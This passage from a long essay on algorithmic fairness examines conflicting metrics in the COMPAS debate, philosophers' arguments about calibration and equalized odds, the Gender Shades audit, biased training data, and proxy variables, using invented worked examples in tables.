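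The experiment has a serious weakness because the computer knew everyone's outcome when it made its selections. It showed that a suitable selection exists, but not that a developer could find it from the information available beforehand. Adding more groups also makes the task harder, because the widest gap in base rates among groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women and white men, is usually larger than the gap between the races or the sexes alone. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues from such experiments that the impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs met in practice. That seems reasonable for two groups with similar, moderate base rates, and an auditor can check whether the base rates are like this before anyone builds a model.

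### Asking why the base rates differ

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, offer a way to choose between conflicting metrics. They start from counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have got the same prediction if they had belonged to a different group. Nobody can observe this directly, but they prove that in certain situations it is equivalent to an ordinary group metric. Which metric it is depends on how the link between group and outcome got into the data.

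| Source of the link | Example | Equivalent metric |
|---|---|---|
| The group affects whether anyone records the outcome | Police are more likely to catch offenders of one race | Demographic parity |
| The group and the outcome both affect who is in the data | Sick people, and people of higher social status, are more likely to have laboratory tests | Equalized odds |
| The group and the predictors both affect who is in the data | A bank has records only of its own customers, whose finances and group influenced their choice of bank | Calibration |

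In the police example, race affects the arrest record but not who commits crimes. A counterfactually fair score can use only information that race does not influence, and here that information has the same distribution in both groups. The scores therefore have the same distribution, so the system flags the same share of each group.

Anthis and Veitch tested the result on census data after adding an invented group and each kind of bias in turn. The gap in the metric that matched the bias was at most 0.004, while the gaps in the other two ranged from 0.08 to 0.82. This confirms the mathematics, but only in data they had built to fit it.

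Applied to COMPAS, the method turns an argument about metrics into one about what causes the difference in arrest rates. This is progress, since evidence can bear on how police make arrests. Someone who blames policing alone should ask for demographic parity, which neither side defended in 2016 and which Chouldechova considers hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. But the proof assumes that group membership has no effect on the outcome. If discrimination leaves people poorer and poverty leads some of them to crime, none of the three situations applies. Green and Hu explain the difference in base rates in much this way. Anthis and Veitch also leave open what it would mean for a Black defendant to have been white, and whether he would then have grown up in the same neighbourhood. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that this question has no good answer.

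### Equal selection against equal errors

Demographic parity has its own conflict with equalized odds. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, who work at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, derive it from the selection rate of a group:

selection rate = *p* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × FPR.

If the error rates are the same in both groups, the selection rates can match only if the base rates are equal or 1 − FNR equals FPR. In the second case, the system selects people who have the outcome at the same rate as people who don't, so it does no better than drawing lots.

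In the last row of the table of options, both groups have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40%, but the system selects 40% of group A and 28% of group B, a ratio of 0.7. In an audit, a hiring system with these rates would satisfy equalized odds exactly but fail the four-fifths rule.

Bargh and colleagues give an invented example of a bank that preselects mortgage applications. Among the applicants, a third of experienced workers would repay on time, but only a tenth of young workers would. If the bank selects 30% of each group, including 70% of those in each group who would repay, it must also select 10% of the experienced workers who would not repay and 26% of the young workers who would not.

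The conflict matters in the Netherlands because official practice leans towards demographic parity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, for example, asks organisations that use profiling to select people for closer investigation whether each group's share of those selected matches its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues want auditors to examine base rates before relying on such a comparison. That is sensible for outcomes that can be recorded reliably, such as repayment of a bank loan. It is harder to do where demographic parity is most popular, because organisations often choose it when they lack the trustworthy record of outcomes needed to calculate base rates. If the record reflects biased policing, the analysis by Anthis and Veitch may support demographic parity even where an audit of base rates would call it into question.

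So Broward County must choose between the metrics, and the theorem does not determine which it should choose. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend a definition. The county would have to decide how bad it is to jail someone who would not have reoffended, compared with releasing someone who will. It would also have to decide whether racial differences in either error rate are worse than having the same score correspond to different reoffending rates for each race. Philosophers have argued that there are reasons of fairness to prefer one of these metrics, but that conclusion does not follow from the identity.

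## Deciding whether any metric is a requirement of fairness

Philosophers have tried to settle the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe by asking which metric, if any, fairness requires. If fairness requires equal false positive rates, a system with unequal rates is unfair, whatever else is true of it. But unequal rates might only be evidence of unfairness, giving an auditor reason to investigate a system that may turn out to be fair. Similarly, if two students sitting next to each other in an exam give identical wrong answers, the examiner has good reason to suspect copying, but the students may have used the same bad textbook. Philosophers call a metric constitutive if failing it is part of what makes a system unfair, and evidential or suggestive if failing it is only a sign of unfairness.

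### Which cases are alike

Most of the arguments start from the principle of treating like cases alike, which can support either equal error rates or predictive parity, depending on what counts as "alike". Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) make this split precise in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* by showing that equalized odds and a close relative of calibration correspond to incompatible interpretations of a single principle of equal chances.

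The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues tried to apply the principle to individuals rather than groups. Their rule is that two people's scores must differ no more than the people themselves differ in ways relevant to the task. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, objects that someone has to measure how different two people are. Suppose one loan applicant earns more and another has a longer credit history. If the bank uses machine learning to decide which trait matters more, it relies on a second predictive system, and someone then has to check whether that system is fair. Equally accurate models may also differ on which people are similar.

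### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for an obviously fair system and then checks which metrics it fails. One fair system that fails a metric is enough to show that the metric is not a requirement of fairness.

In his example, each person receives at random a weighted coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A second random draw sends people to room A or room B. The system has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

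Suppose room A has ten people with coins marked 0.8 and ten with coins marked 0.4, while room B has ten at 0.6 and ten at 0.2. These are the results to expect on average:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, lands heads | 8 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, lands tails | 2 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, lands heads | 4 | 2 |
| Predicted tails, lands tails | 6 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 25% | 33% |
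| False negative rate | 33% | 25% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 80% | 60% |

The system fails both equalized odds and predictive parity, but it is hard to say whom it has wronged. It reads every label the same way, ignores the rooms, and predicts as well as any system could. It also satisfies calibration within groups, because a coin marked 0.8 lands heads 80% of the time in either room.

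The metrics can fail even when both rooms have the same base rate, as they do in Hedden's own example. A critic therefore can't blame the failures only on the base rates of 60% in room A and 40% in room B, even though, by the impossibility theorem, metrics conflict when base rates differ. Hedden's room A has twelve coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and eight with a 0.125 chance, and his room B has ten at 0.6 and ten at 0.4, so ten of the twenty coins in each room should land heads. The false positive rates are still 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. Of the eleven metrics Hedden considers, all except calibration fail at once, because room A contains mostly clear cases, while every coin in room B could easily go either way.

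Hedden concludes that none of the ten metrics other than calibration is a requirement of fairness. His conclusion about calibration is weaker. The coin example can't rule it out as a requirement, because a system that reads the coins' true chances off their labels is bound to be calibrated. He therefore argues for calibration separately, on the grounds that a score with different evidential value for two groups seems to treat people differently because of their group.

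Hedden also asks only whether the *predictions* are unfair to people because of the group they belong to. Fair predictions can still contribute to an unjust practice. He compares this to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city could scrap the charge, but it might do better to keep it and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, a court could keep a fair score and change the thresholds, or the government could address the inequality behind the base rates. Hedden accepts that such remedies may be politically impossible, and that this is sometimes a good reason to change or abandon a system whose predictions are fair.

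### When the groups have a history

Hedden admits that his rooms differ from races, since nobody has oppressed the people in room B and being in a room does not affect anyone's coin, but he argues that a counterexample does not have to be realistic. As a matter of logic he is right, and his example refutes the claim that *every* fair system has equal error rates. It doesn't settle whether fairness requires equal error rates between groups with a history of injustice.

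Some philosophers take that view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone object to models that predict worse for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one, if the developers could fix this without making predictions for the advantaged group unreasonably worse. They call this "situated predictive justice", because the reasons to care about the gap come from the actual situation and need not hold in every imaginable world. Someone who endorses a model that works badly for a group because of past injustice helps keep that injustice going. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue along similar lines. The coin example is not a counterexample to Lazar and Stone's condition, because nobody could improve the predictions for room B.

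In a direct reply to Hedden, Hertweck and three colleagues argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints (summarised in Hertweck 2023, *People are not coins*). In Hedden's case, a coin's label describes that coin, whereas a defendant's COMPAS score is based on how often police rearrested other people with similar records.

Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. A poor person who would certainly repay a loan may have no way to show it, because the bank's data don't distinguish them from neighbours who wouldn't. David Gray Grant, who defends a modified version of equalized odds as a requirement of fair procedure, calls this "evidentiary unfairness".

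Calibrated scores can lead a bank to reject everyone in one group, even when both groups repay at the same rate. A hypothetical bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in each group would repay. People in the first group have long credit histories, so the bank can score 50 of them at 0.9 and the other 50 at 0.1. People in the second group have almost no credit history, so they all get 0.5. The bank lends to anyone who scores above 0.6, which means 50 people in the first group and no one in the second.

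| | Long histories | Short histories |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 50 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 45 | 0 |
| Would repay but are refused | 5 | 50 |

Every score is correct on average, but the bank turns away every reliable borrower in the second group. As in Hedden's rooms, the base rates are equal and one group's cases are less clear. But here the bank could find out more about its applicants, for example by asking for rent receipts. If it could do so cheaply and does not, applicants with short histories have a good complaint, and their false negative rate of 100% draws attention to it. Hedden and Long, another defender of calibration, accept that calibration alone does not make a system fair.

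Hedden extends his argument from coins to people by imagining that someone sorts real individuals into rooms at random. Chance could then leave the rooms with unequal error rates, although nobody would be worse off because of their room. A large gap could easily arise with twenty people in each room, but it is very unlikely with thousands. If a lottery had divided the Broward County defendants who were not arrested again into two groups of the same sizes as the Black and white ones, the false positive rates would have differed by no more than about 3 percentage points 95% of the time. The actual gap was 21 points, so something other than chance caused it, though that may be the difference in base rates rather than a fault in the score.

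### Long's student with the wrong grade

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues directly against requiring equal false positive rates. In his view, a procedure is fair if it gives appropriate weight to the interests of everyone it puts at risk, and its thresholds reflect that weight. If wrongful detention is equally bad for all defendants, a court should use one threshold. If detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities, a higher threshold for them may be justified. In both cases, the right threshold depends on how much harm mistakes do. But equalizing false positive rates generally requires different thresholds when base rates differ, even if mistakes harm everyone equally.

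Long gives the example of a teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Receive a B | 10 | 20 |
| Receive a B but deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of Bs that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of A papers that receive a B | 10% | 40% |

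Filbert, in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, since a B there is just as likely to be wrong. Long argues that if Filbert has no reason to prefer section 1, he has no complaint of unfair procedure based on the gap, and that if nobody has such a complaint, the gap does not make the procedure unfair.

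A student can even be better off in the section with the higher error rate. Suppose the teacher marks section 1 more harshly and gives 12 Bs there, a quarter of them wrong. Then 15% of the A papers in section 1 receive a B, still far below the 40% in section 2, but Filbert is now better off where he is.

This is a good answer to Filbert, but the example leaves out how the A papers in the two sections differ. The teacher uses the same standard in both, so if the A papers were alike, she would misjudge the same share of them. She misjudges 40% in section 2 and 10% in section 1, so more of the A papers in section 2 must look like B papers. Perhaps the students in section 2 went to schools that never taught the style she expects. Moving Filbert to section 1 still wouldn't help him, but he would have a reasonable complaint about the standard, and the difference in false positive rates would have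 been a sign of the problem. This would be an example of what Grant calls evidentiary unfairness.

Long's other main argument concerns a county that uses COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. To equalize false positive rates, the county would have to set a higher bar for Black defendants, and so refuse money to some of them while paying white defendants with the same risk. Long thinks equalizing these rates is appealing in bail decisions only because the group with the higher base rate there is also the disadvantaged one.

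He also explains why equal false positive rates seem attractive. Suppose 50 men and 100 women are known to be short enough for a caving trip that has 120 places. A fair lottery gives each of them a one in five chance of being left out, so qualified men and women are excluded at the same rate. The organisers can do this because they know who qualifies. A judge does not know which defendants would stay out of trouble, and can equalise rates of wrongful detention between groups only by applying different standards to people with the same estimated risk.

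### What a calibrated score means for one person

Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration does not ensure that a score "means the same thing" whoever receives it, because everyone belongs to many groups. This challenges the reason calibration looks like the natural requirement of fairness once the other metrics are rejected.

In Hu's example, a system gives everyone in the following table a score of 8 out of 10. The percentages are the share of each group that has the outcome, and all eight groups are the same size.

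| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

At a score of 8, the system is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, but not by sex. Emily, a white woman aged 20, has this score. It indicates a risk of 80% if she is classed as a white person, 67.5% as a woman and 70% as a white woman of 20. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates do not determine which group to use. Calibration by race gives Emily's risk only if race is the right way to group her. Defenders of calibration assume that it is, without argument.

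Checking more groups for calibration doesn't remove the difficulty. An imperfect system is always miscalibrated for some group, because one can define a group as the people it gets wrong. "Multicalibration" calibrates scores across many overlapping groups. Hu accepts that this can improve predictions, but says it makes two people's scores mean the same thing only to the extent that it solves the reference class problem for both of them.

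A defender can instead say that calibration is fair to *groups*. Hu thinks this would do little to reassure Emily, who wants to know whether the court has judged her correctly. In Hedden's version, miscalibration treats her worse because of her group. But the system calculates her score from many features at once, so comparing rates cannot show that one of her groups is the reason for the result.

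Hu's argument refutes the claim that calibration by race makes any two people's scores comparable. It also explains why the coin example supports calibration so strongly. Each coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, so the reference class problem does not arise.

Long's case for calibration is harder to dismiss. Suppose a court detains everyone with a score of 8, and that score means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants. Among every 100 people detained with that score in each group, 20 white defendants and 40 Black defendants would not have been rearrested. The court therefore makes this mistake twice as often among Black defendants with that score, and we can see this without knowing which 40 they are or what each one's true risk was. Hu does not deny that calibration might matter for some other reason, and says that people who use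 it only as a diagnostic are likely to keep supporting it.

Calibration may also require a system to use group membership. In a variation of Hedden's example, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that the coins in room A have a 10% chance of heads and those in room B have a 30% chance. The system can be calibrated only by basing its predictions on the room. In court, this could mean basing a defendant's score on race. Hedden would rather give up the rule against using group membership than calibration, but many people who want fair courts would make the opposite choice.

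Others reject calibration as a general requirement of fairness or accept it only in some cases. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, argues against the requirement by comparing risk scores with discrimination in hiring. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, describe one case in which miscalibration between groups implies unfairness and another in which it doesn't, depending on how the scores affect people's interests.

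### Comparing averages, or comparing matched pairs

Eva denies that calibration is necessary and proposes a requirement that he calls base rate tracking:

average score of group A − average score of group B = base rate of A − base rate of B.

If 50% of one group and 40% of another will reoffend, their average scores should differ by 10 percentage points. A larger gap exaggerates the difference between the groups, and a smaller one understates it. Eva thinks it would be plainly unfair to women if a system predicted similar rates for women and men when women reoffended much less.

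His counterexample to calibration is a system that scores drivers by their credit rating alone. This table gives the results per 80 drivers, with equal numbers in each row.

| Drivers | Accidents the score predicts | Actual accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 4 | 3 |
| Young, bad credit | 8 | 3 |
| Old, good credit | 4 | 2 |
| Old, bad credit | 8 | 4 |

Among drivers predicted to have 4 accidents, young drivers average 3 and old drivers average 2, so the system is not calibrated by age. But the average prediction is 6 for both ages, and both actually average 3 accidents. Eva concludes that the system favours neither age group. Hu disagrees, because an old driver with good credit gains nothing when old drivers with bad credit are treated leniently. Young drivers with bad credit also get twice the score of other young drivers, although they are no more dangerous.

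Base rate tracking is more persuasive as an addition to a weaker version of calibration, which requires only that each score correspond to the same rate of the outcome in both groups, even if that rate differs from the score. Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of people with a score of 0.9 reoffend, as do 40% of people with a score of 0.1. If 80 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B get the higher score, the base rates are 56% and 44%, but the average scores are 0.74 and 0.26. The groups differ by 12 points in base rate and 48 points in average score, yet the system passes the weaker test. COMPAS passes it too, which is why Crespo, Rando and colleagues, in *Reevaluating COMPAS*, re-examine the score using base rate tracking.

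The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences in risk, as when airport staff screen every passenger's bag. Eva could answer that this example concerns how staff use an estimate of risk, not whether the estimate is fair.

Hedden's coin example doesn't count against Eva's proposal either, because fully calibrated scores always average out to the base rate, so a calibrated system always meets Eva's requirement. But the proposal does not end the conflict between metrics. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that the two are incompatible outside trivial cases, even though base rate tracking is weaker than calibration. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration in another way, to a condition they call Spanning, which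 is compatible with equalized odds.

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, proposes keeping both of the original metrics, predictive parity and equalized odds, but checking them among matched pairs of people from the two groups who are similar in everything except the trait in question. Suppose that 60% of people with long criminal records and 20% of people with short ones reoffend, whatever their group. A court flags everyone with a long record. In group A, 80 of 100 people have long records, compared with 20 of 100 in group B.

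| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, everyone | 67% | 11% |
| False positive rate, matched pairs | 33% | 33% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend, everyone | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend, matched pairs | 60% | 60% |

Matching equalizes the base rates, which removes the conflict. But the matched comparison uses only 40 people from each group and leaves out 60 people in group A with long records. If those records are long because police patrol their streets more heavily, the comparison excludes the people with the strongest grievance. Matching also assumes that race can be separated from everything associated with it, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny.

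### Equal care and the balance of errors

Babic and Johnson King (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people in one group relative to another, not on the outcomes for each group. They draw on P. F. Strawson's idea that we resent people who fail to show us the goodwill we are entitled to expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group and treat a difference as evidence of unfairness, though other facts can outweigh it.

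The threshold a court sets for detaining people can show its attitude toward them. If a court detains people whose risk is above a threshold *t*, and wants its mistakes to do as little harm as possible, it must consider a wrongful detention *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) times as bad as a wrongful release. A court that detains white defendants above 0.7 and Black defendants above 0.5 therefore considers a wrongful detention 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful release if the defendant is white, but only equally bad if the defendant is Black. Unless the court can point to a real difference in harm, it cares less about Black defendants than about white defendants.

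In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) reaches the same ratio by distinguishing belief from action. Hellman considers predictive parity the wrong kind of measure because it helps a judge decide what to *believe* about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns how people *act*. But judges act on what they believe, so the distinction is less sharp than it seems. Some philosophers also think that a belief can itself wrong someone, as when a guest at a club assumes that a Black man is staff.

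COMPAS produced 805 false positives and 532 false negatives for Black defendants, a ratio of about 1.5. For white defendants, it produced 349 and 461, a ratio of about 0.76. Hellman takes such a difference in ratios as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the system is compounding an earlier injustice. She does not think the difference is itself unfair, because the ratio also depends on base rates.

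Hedden's rooms support her caution. The system uses a threshold of 0.5 in both rooms, so it weighs false positives and false negatives equally. Yet its ratio of false positives to false negatives is three to one in room A and one to one in room B. An auditor should therefore look at the thresholds first, and use the ratio of errors only when the thresholds are hidden.

### How strong the evidence is

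These philosophers disagree about what fairness requires, but several agree that a gap in a metric can be evidence of unfairness. Hedden says that failing one of the metrics he rejects may be prima facie evidence, and Hellman says something similar about error ratios.

| | Metric | What failing it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hedden | Calibration within groups | Perhaps unfairness |
| Hedden | The ten other metrics | At most evidence of unfairness |
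| Long | Calibration within groups | Unfairness, if the thresholds are otherwise right |
| Long | Equal false positive rates | No unfairness in itself, but a reason to look closer |
| Grant | A modified version of equalized odds | Unfairness |
| Lazar and Stone | Accuracy for a disadvantaged group | Unfairness, if developers could reasonably improve it |
| Eva | Base rate tracking | Unfairness |
| Hellman; Babic and Johnson King | Ratio of false positives to false negatives | Evidence of unfairness |

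A gap between groups is strong evidence of unfairness only if it is much more likely to appear when a system is unfair than when it is fair. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, shows that some gaps are bound to appear. Suppose that higher scores mean higher risk, that a score means the same for both groups, and that one group becomes steadily more common relative to the other as scores rise. If a court applies one threshold to everybody, the group with the higher base rate must have a higher false positive rate, a lower false negative rate and a higher share of flags that are correct.

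COMPAS has all three of these differences. The error rates that ProPublica reported are therefore weak evidence that the score is faulty, since a calibrated score with one threshold could have produced the same pattern. They are better evidence that the groups differed in some way before the software scored anyone. To judge whether that difference is unfair, an auditor has to find out why police rearrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones.

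When base rates are equal, an auditor has more reason to be suspicious of a disparity, because a difference in base rates can't explain it. But Hedden's rooms and the invented bank both have equal base rates, and in both cases the scores are less informative for one group than for the other. Hedden's system is fair, and nothing more can be learned about the coins, whereas the bank can look for better records.

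## Auditing and correcting the training data

Better records help only if the bank's existing ones are inaccurate or too few. Suppose they show that 10% of borrowers in group A defaulted and 20% in group B, and a system trained on them gives group B lower scores. Loan officers may have been quicker to record a late payment as a default for borrowers in group B. Or the records may cover only 20 borrowers from group B, four of whom defaulted. If the true rate were 10%, chance alone would produce four or more defaults about 13% of the time. Or the figures may be right, and members of group B default more often because employers pay them less for the same work.

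The bank can deal with the first fault by checking its entries and with the second by finding more borrowers, but in the third case it has nothing to correct. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that accurate data reflect. She thinks people who call data biased usually have only the first kind in mind.

### When the record is wrong about one group

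The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes measurement errors as often unavoidable, and as morally concerning only when they are larger for one group than for another. In its example, an employer uses references to judge how reliable applicants are, but past managers were more likely to hold an occasional absence against a woman than against a man.

Suppose 80 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women are reliable. Managers wrongly describe 5% of the reliable men and 25% of the reliable women as unreliable, but they describe every unreliable worker correctly. The references would then list 76 men and 60 women as reliable. As with arrest records, collecting more references of the same kind would not correct this error.

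An employer who knows how many reliable people the references miss can recover the true rate:

true rate = recorded rate ÷ (1 − share of reliable people the record misses).

For women this gives 60% ÷ 0.75, or 80%. But someone must first find the 25% figure by checking a sample of references against a better source, such as attendance logs. The formula also corrects only the group's rate. It doesn't identify the 20 women the managers misdescribed, and a system that scores individuals needs that information. For unreported crimes there is no better source, so any correction depends on an assumption about how many crimes the police miss in each group.

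### Too few faces of one kind

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) is the best-known audit associated with groups missing from training data, though it is now mainly of historical interest. In spring 2017, they tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies people in photographs as male or female. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, chosen because many legislators in these countries are women. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers merged into "lighter" and "darker".

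| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The paper labels these rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but its totals for men and women work out only if they are the share of each group that the software got wrong.)

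Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people in the photographs but at least 61% of each system's errors. Lower-quality portraits from some African parliaments might have explained this result, so the researchers also looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and consistent. The systems still misclassified between 24% and 36% of darker-skinned women there, and Microsoft's made no errors on anyone else. The check is somewhat less reliable for lighter-skinned people, because the South African sample included only 91 of them, about 27 of whom were women.

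None of the companies had disclosed its training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could only suggest that it contained few faces like those of the misclassified women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this suggestion as a finding. They did audit two public collections of photographs that developers use for testing, and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the first, a US government benchmark. If software failed on 35% of them, its overall error rate on that benchmark would rise by only about 1.5 percentage points, so a company could easily have overlooked the problem.

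The gap has since narrowed. According to Prospect's *How to make better algorithms*, models do better on darker faces once companies supply better data. Companies did not always get the photographs decently, though, and error rates don't show how they got them. IBM used images from Bollywood films, while Google allegedly sent contractors to offer dark-skinned homeless people $5 gift cards for pictures of their faces.

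### A representative sample can still be too small

"Representative data" can mean that each group makes up the same share of the data as of the population, or that each group has enough cases for the system to work equally well for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these are different requirements, and they usually conflict for a small group.

Suppose a company can afford 10,000 photographs, and 4 per cent of the population belongs to a minority. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the system learns about each group only from photographs of that group, and that its error rate for a group with *n* photographs is 100 ÷ √*n* per cent.

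| | Photographs (majority / minority) | Error rate (majority / minority) | Error rate in the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | 9,600 / 400 | 1.0% / 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Equal numbers | 5,000 / 5,000 | 1.4% / 1.4% | 1.4% |

The representative sample gives the lower overall error rate, but the software fails minority users five times as often as everyone else. Using equal numbers from each group removes that gap but slightly raises the error rate for the majority. If the company can pay for another 9,200 photographs of minority faces, neither group has to accept a higher error rate. An audit that checks only whether the data match the census tests the first demand but not the second.

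Equal numbers of each group in the training data do not guarantee equal accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research that traced part of the problem with face software to its use of celebrity photographs. Famous women tend to wear more make-up than other women, so the software learned to treat make-up as a sign that a face was female, and then did worse on women who weren't famous. Famous and other men differ less in their use of make-up. A developer who counted faces by sex would have found nothing wrong, and adding more actresses would have made no difference. The data lacked women who weren't famous, and demographic forms don't record fame.

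The encyclopedia leaves open whether this kind of error is unfair or merely a mistake. The answer could depend on what harm the error does, or on whether one sees the make-up itself as the result of unjust expectations of women.

### Deleting labels and choosing them

Most large image collections come from the web, because photographing people with their consent is slow and expensive. ImageNet, which holds fourteen million labelled images, helped start the current era of AI. The essay *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who’s the Fairest of Them All?* recounts that critics later objected to its offensive labels and problematic images, and to its creators' failure to ask anyone's permission. The creators blurred the faces in 2021.

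Removing an insulting label from a collection of people's photographs is an easy decision, but it does not settle which labels the collection should have. The software audited in *Gender Shades* used two labels, female and male, neither of them offensive. The companies never explained whether these referred to sex or gender identity, and Buolamwini and Gebru note that two labels cannot account for transgender people. They had to use the same labels for their audit, and assigned them based on names, titles and appearance. Even if a system matched their labels on all 1,270 portraits, someone could still reasonably ask why software should sort faces this way.

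Race labels raise the same problem, since countries classify people differently and some refuse to collect the data. This is partly why Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead, though they acknowledge that their scale is also skewed toward lighter skin, with three of its six types covering people seen as white.

Even collecting data to find bias can wrong the people in it. In 2018 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a varied set of labeled Flickr photographs that researchers could use to test software. People sued IBM under an Illinois privacy law for processing their faces without consent, and also sued Microsoft and Google for using the set. IBM withdrew the set. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who’s the Fairest of Them All?* points out that other collections of Flickr photographs, which nobody had built with fairness in mind, stayed online without lawsuits. Developers could use stock photographs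 instead, but these are too polished to resemble ordinary life. They could also generate artificial faces, but they would have to decide in advance how people vary.

### Why deleting race or sex fails

Another common correction is to delete the column for race or sex. Suppose a lender deletes race but keeps the postcode. It has 1,000 applicants from North, of whom 900 are white and 100 are Black, and 1,000 from South, where the numbers are reversed. The lender approves applicants from any area with a predicted repayment rate above 80%, so everyone from North gets a loan and nobody from South does. This gives loans to 90% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants.

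Two quite different situations could lead to this result:

| Share who would repay | White, North | Black, North | White, South | Black, South | All North | All South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the postcode matters | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Only race matters | 90% | 70% | 90% | 70% | 88% | 72% |

People often call the postcode a "proxy" for race, meaning a trait that stands in for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares several accounts of what this means, which lead to different conclusions about the table.

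If a proxy is any trait that correlates strongly with the group, the postcode is a proxy in both rows. The correlation is simple to compute, but someone has to decide how strong it must be, and whether the trait must predict the group or the group must predict the trait. Almost all graduates of women's colleges are women, for example, but most women never attended one. The US Supreme Court faced a similar question in 1979, when nearly all veterans were men and Massachusetts gave veterans preference for state jobs. The court declined to treat this as a preference for men, partly because many non-veterans were also men.

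On a second account, a trait is a proxy if it predicts the outcome *only* because it correlates with the group. The postcode is then a proxy in the second row but not in the first. A good reason to adopt this test is that a ban on using race would achieve little if lenders could use a trait whose entire predictive value came from race. But real postcodes also reflect income and wealth, which affect repayment directly, so the test would not count them as proxies, even though they are the example people usually have in mind. An auditor also cannot apply the test here, because telling the two rows apart requires comparing Black and white borrowers within each postcode, and the lender has deleted the race column.

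A third account looks at why the correlation exists. If Black families live in South because landlords and banks once kept them out of North, the postcode is a proxy for race in both rows. (There is also a legal view that a trait becomes a proxy when someone uses it on purpose to select by race. That covers a lender who draws a line around South to avoid Black borrowers, but not one who has never thought about race.)

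Smoking is harder to classify. In an example from Giovanola and Tiribelli, an insurer deletes race and other sensitive traits from its data, then charges smokers more. Suppose 30% of people in poor districts smoke, compared with 10% elsewhere, and each smoker pays an extra $1,000 a year. The average surcharge is then $300 per person in the poor districts and $100 elsewhere, whichever sensitive traits the insurer deletes. Most people in the poor districts don't smoke, so the correlation is weak. Smoking also makes people ill whether they are rich or poor, so it predicts costs independently of wealth. It could count as a proxy only on the historical account, and only if injustice explains why so many people in poor districts smoke. Someone who regards smoking as a free choice will deny that it does, and the insurer's data can't settle the disagreement.

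### Accurate records of an unjust world

On the historical account, using a trait can be objectionable even when the data about it are accurate. Hellman explains why with the case of Amy, whose partner abuses her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that sets accurate prices charges her more. The insurer did not abuse Amy, but by raising her premium because of the abuse, it adds a financial harm to the physical one.

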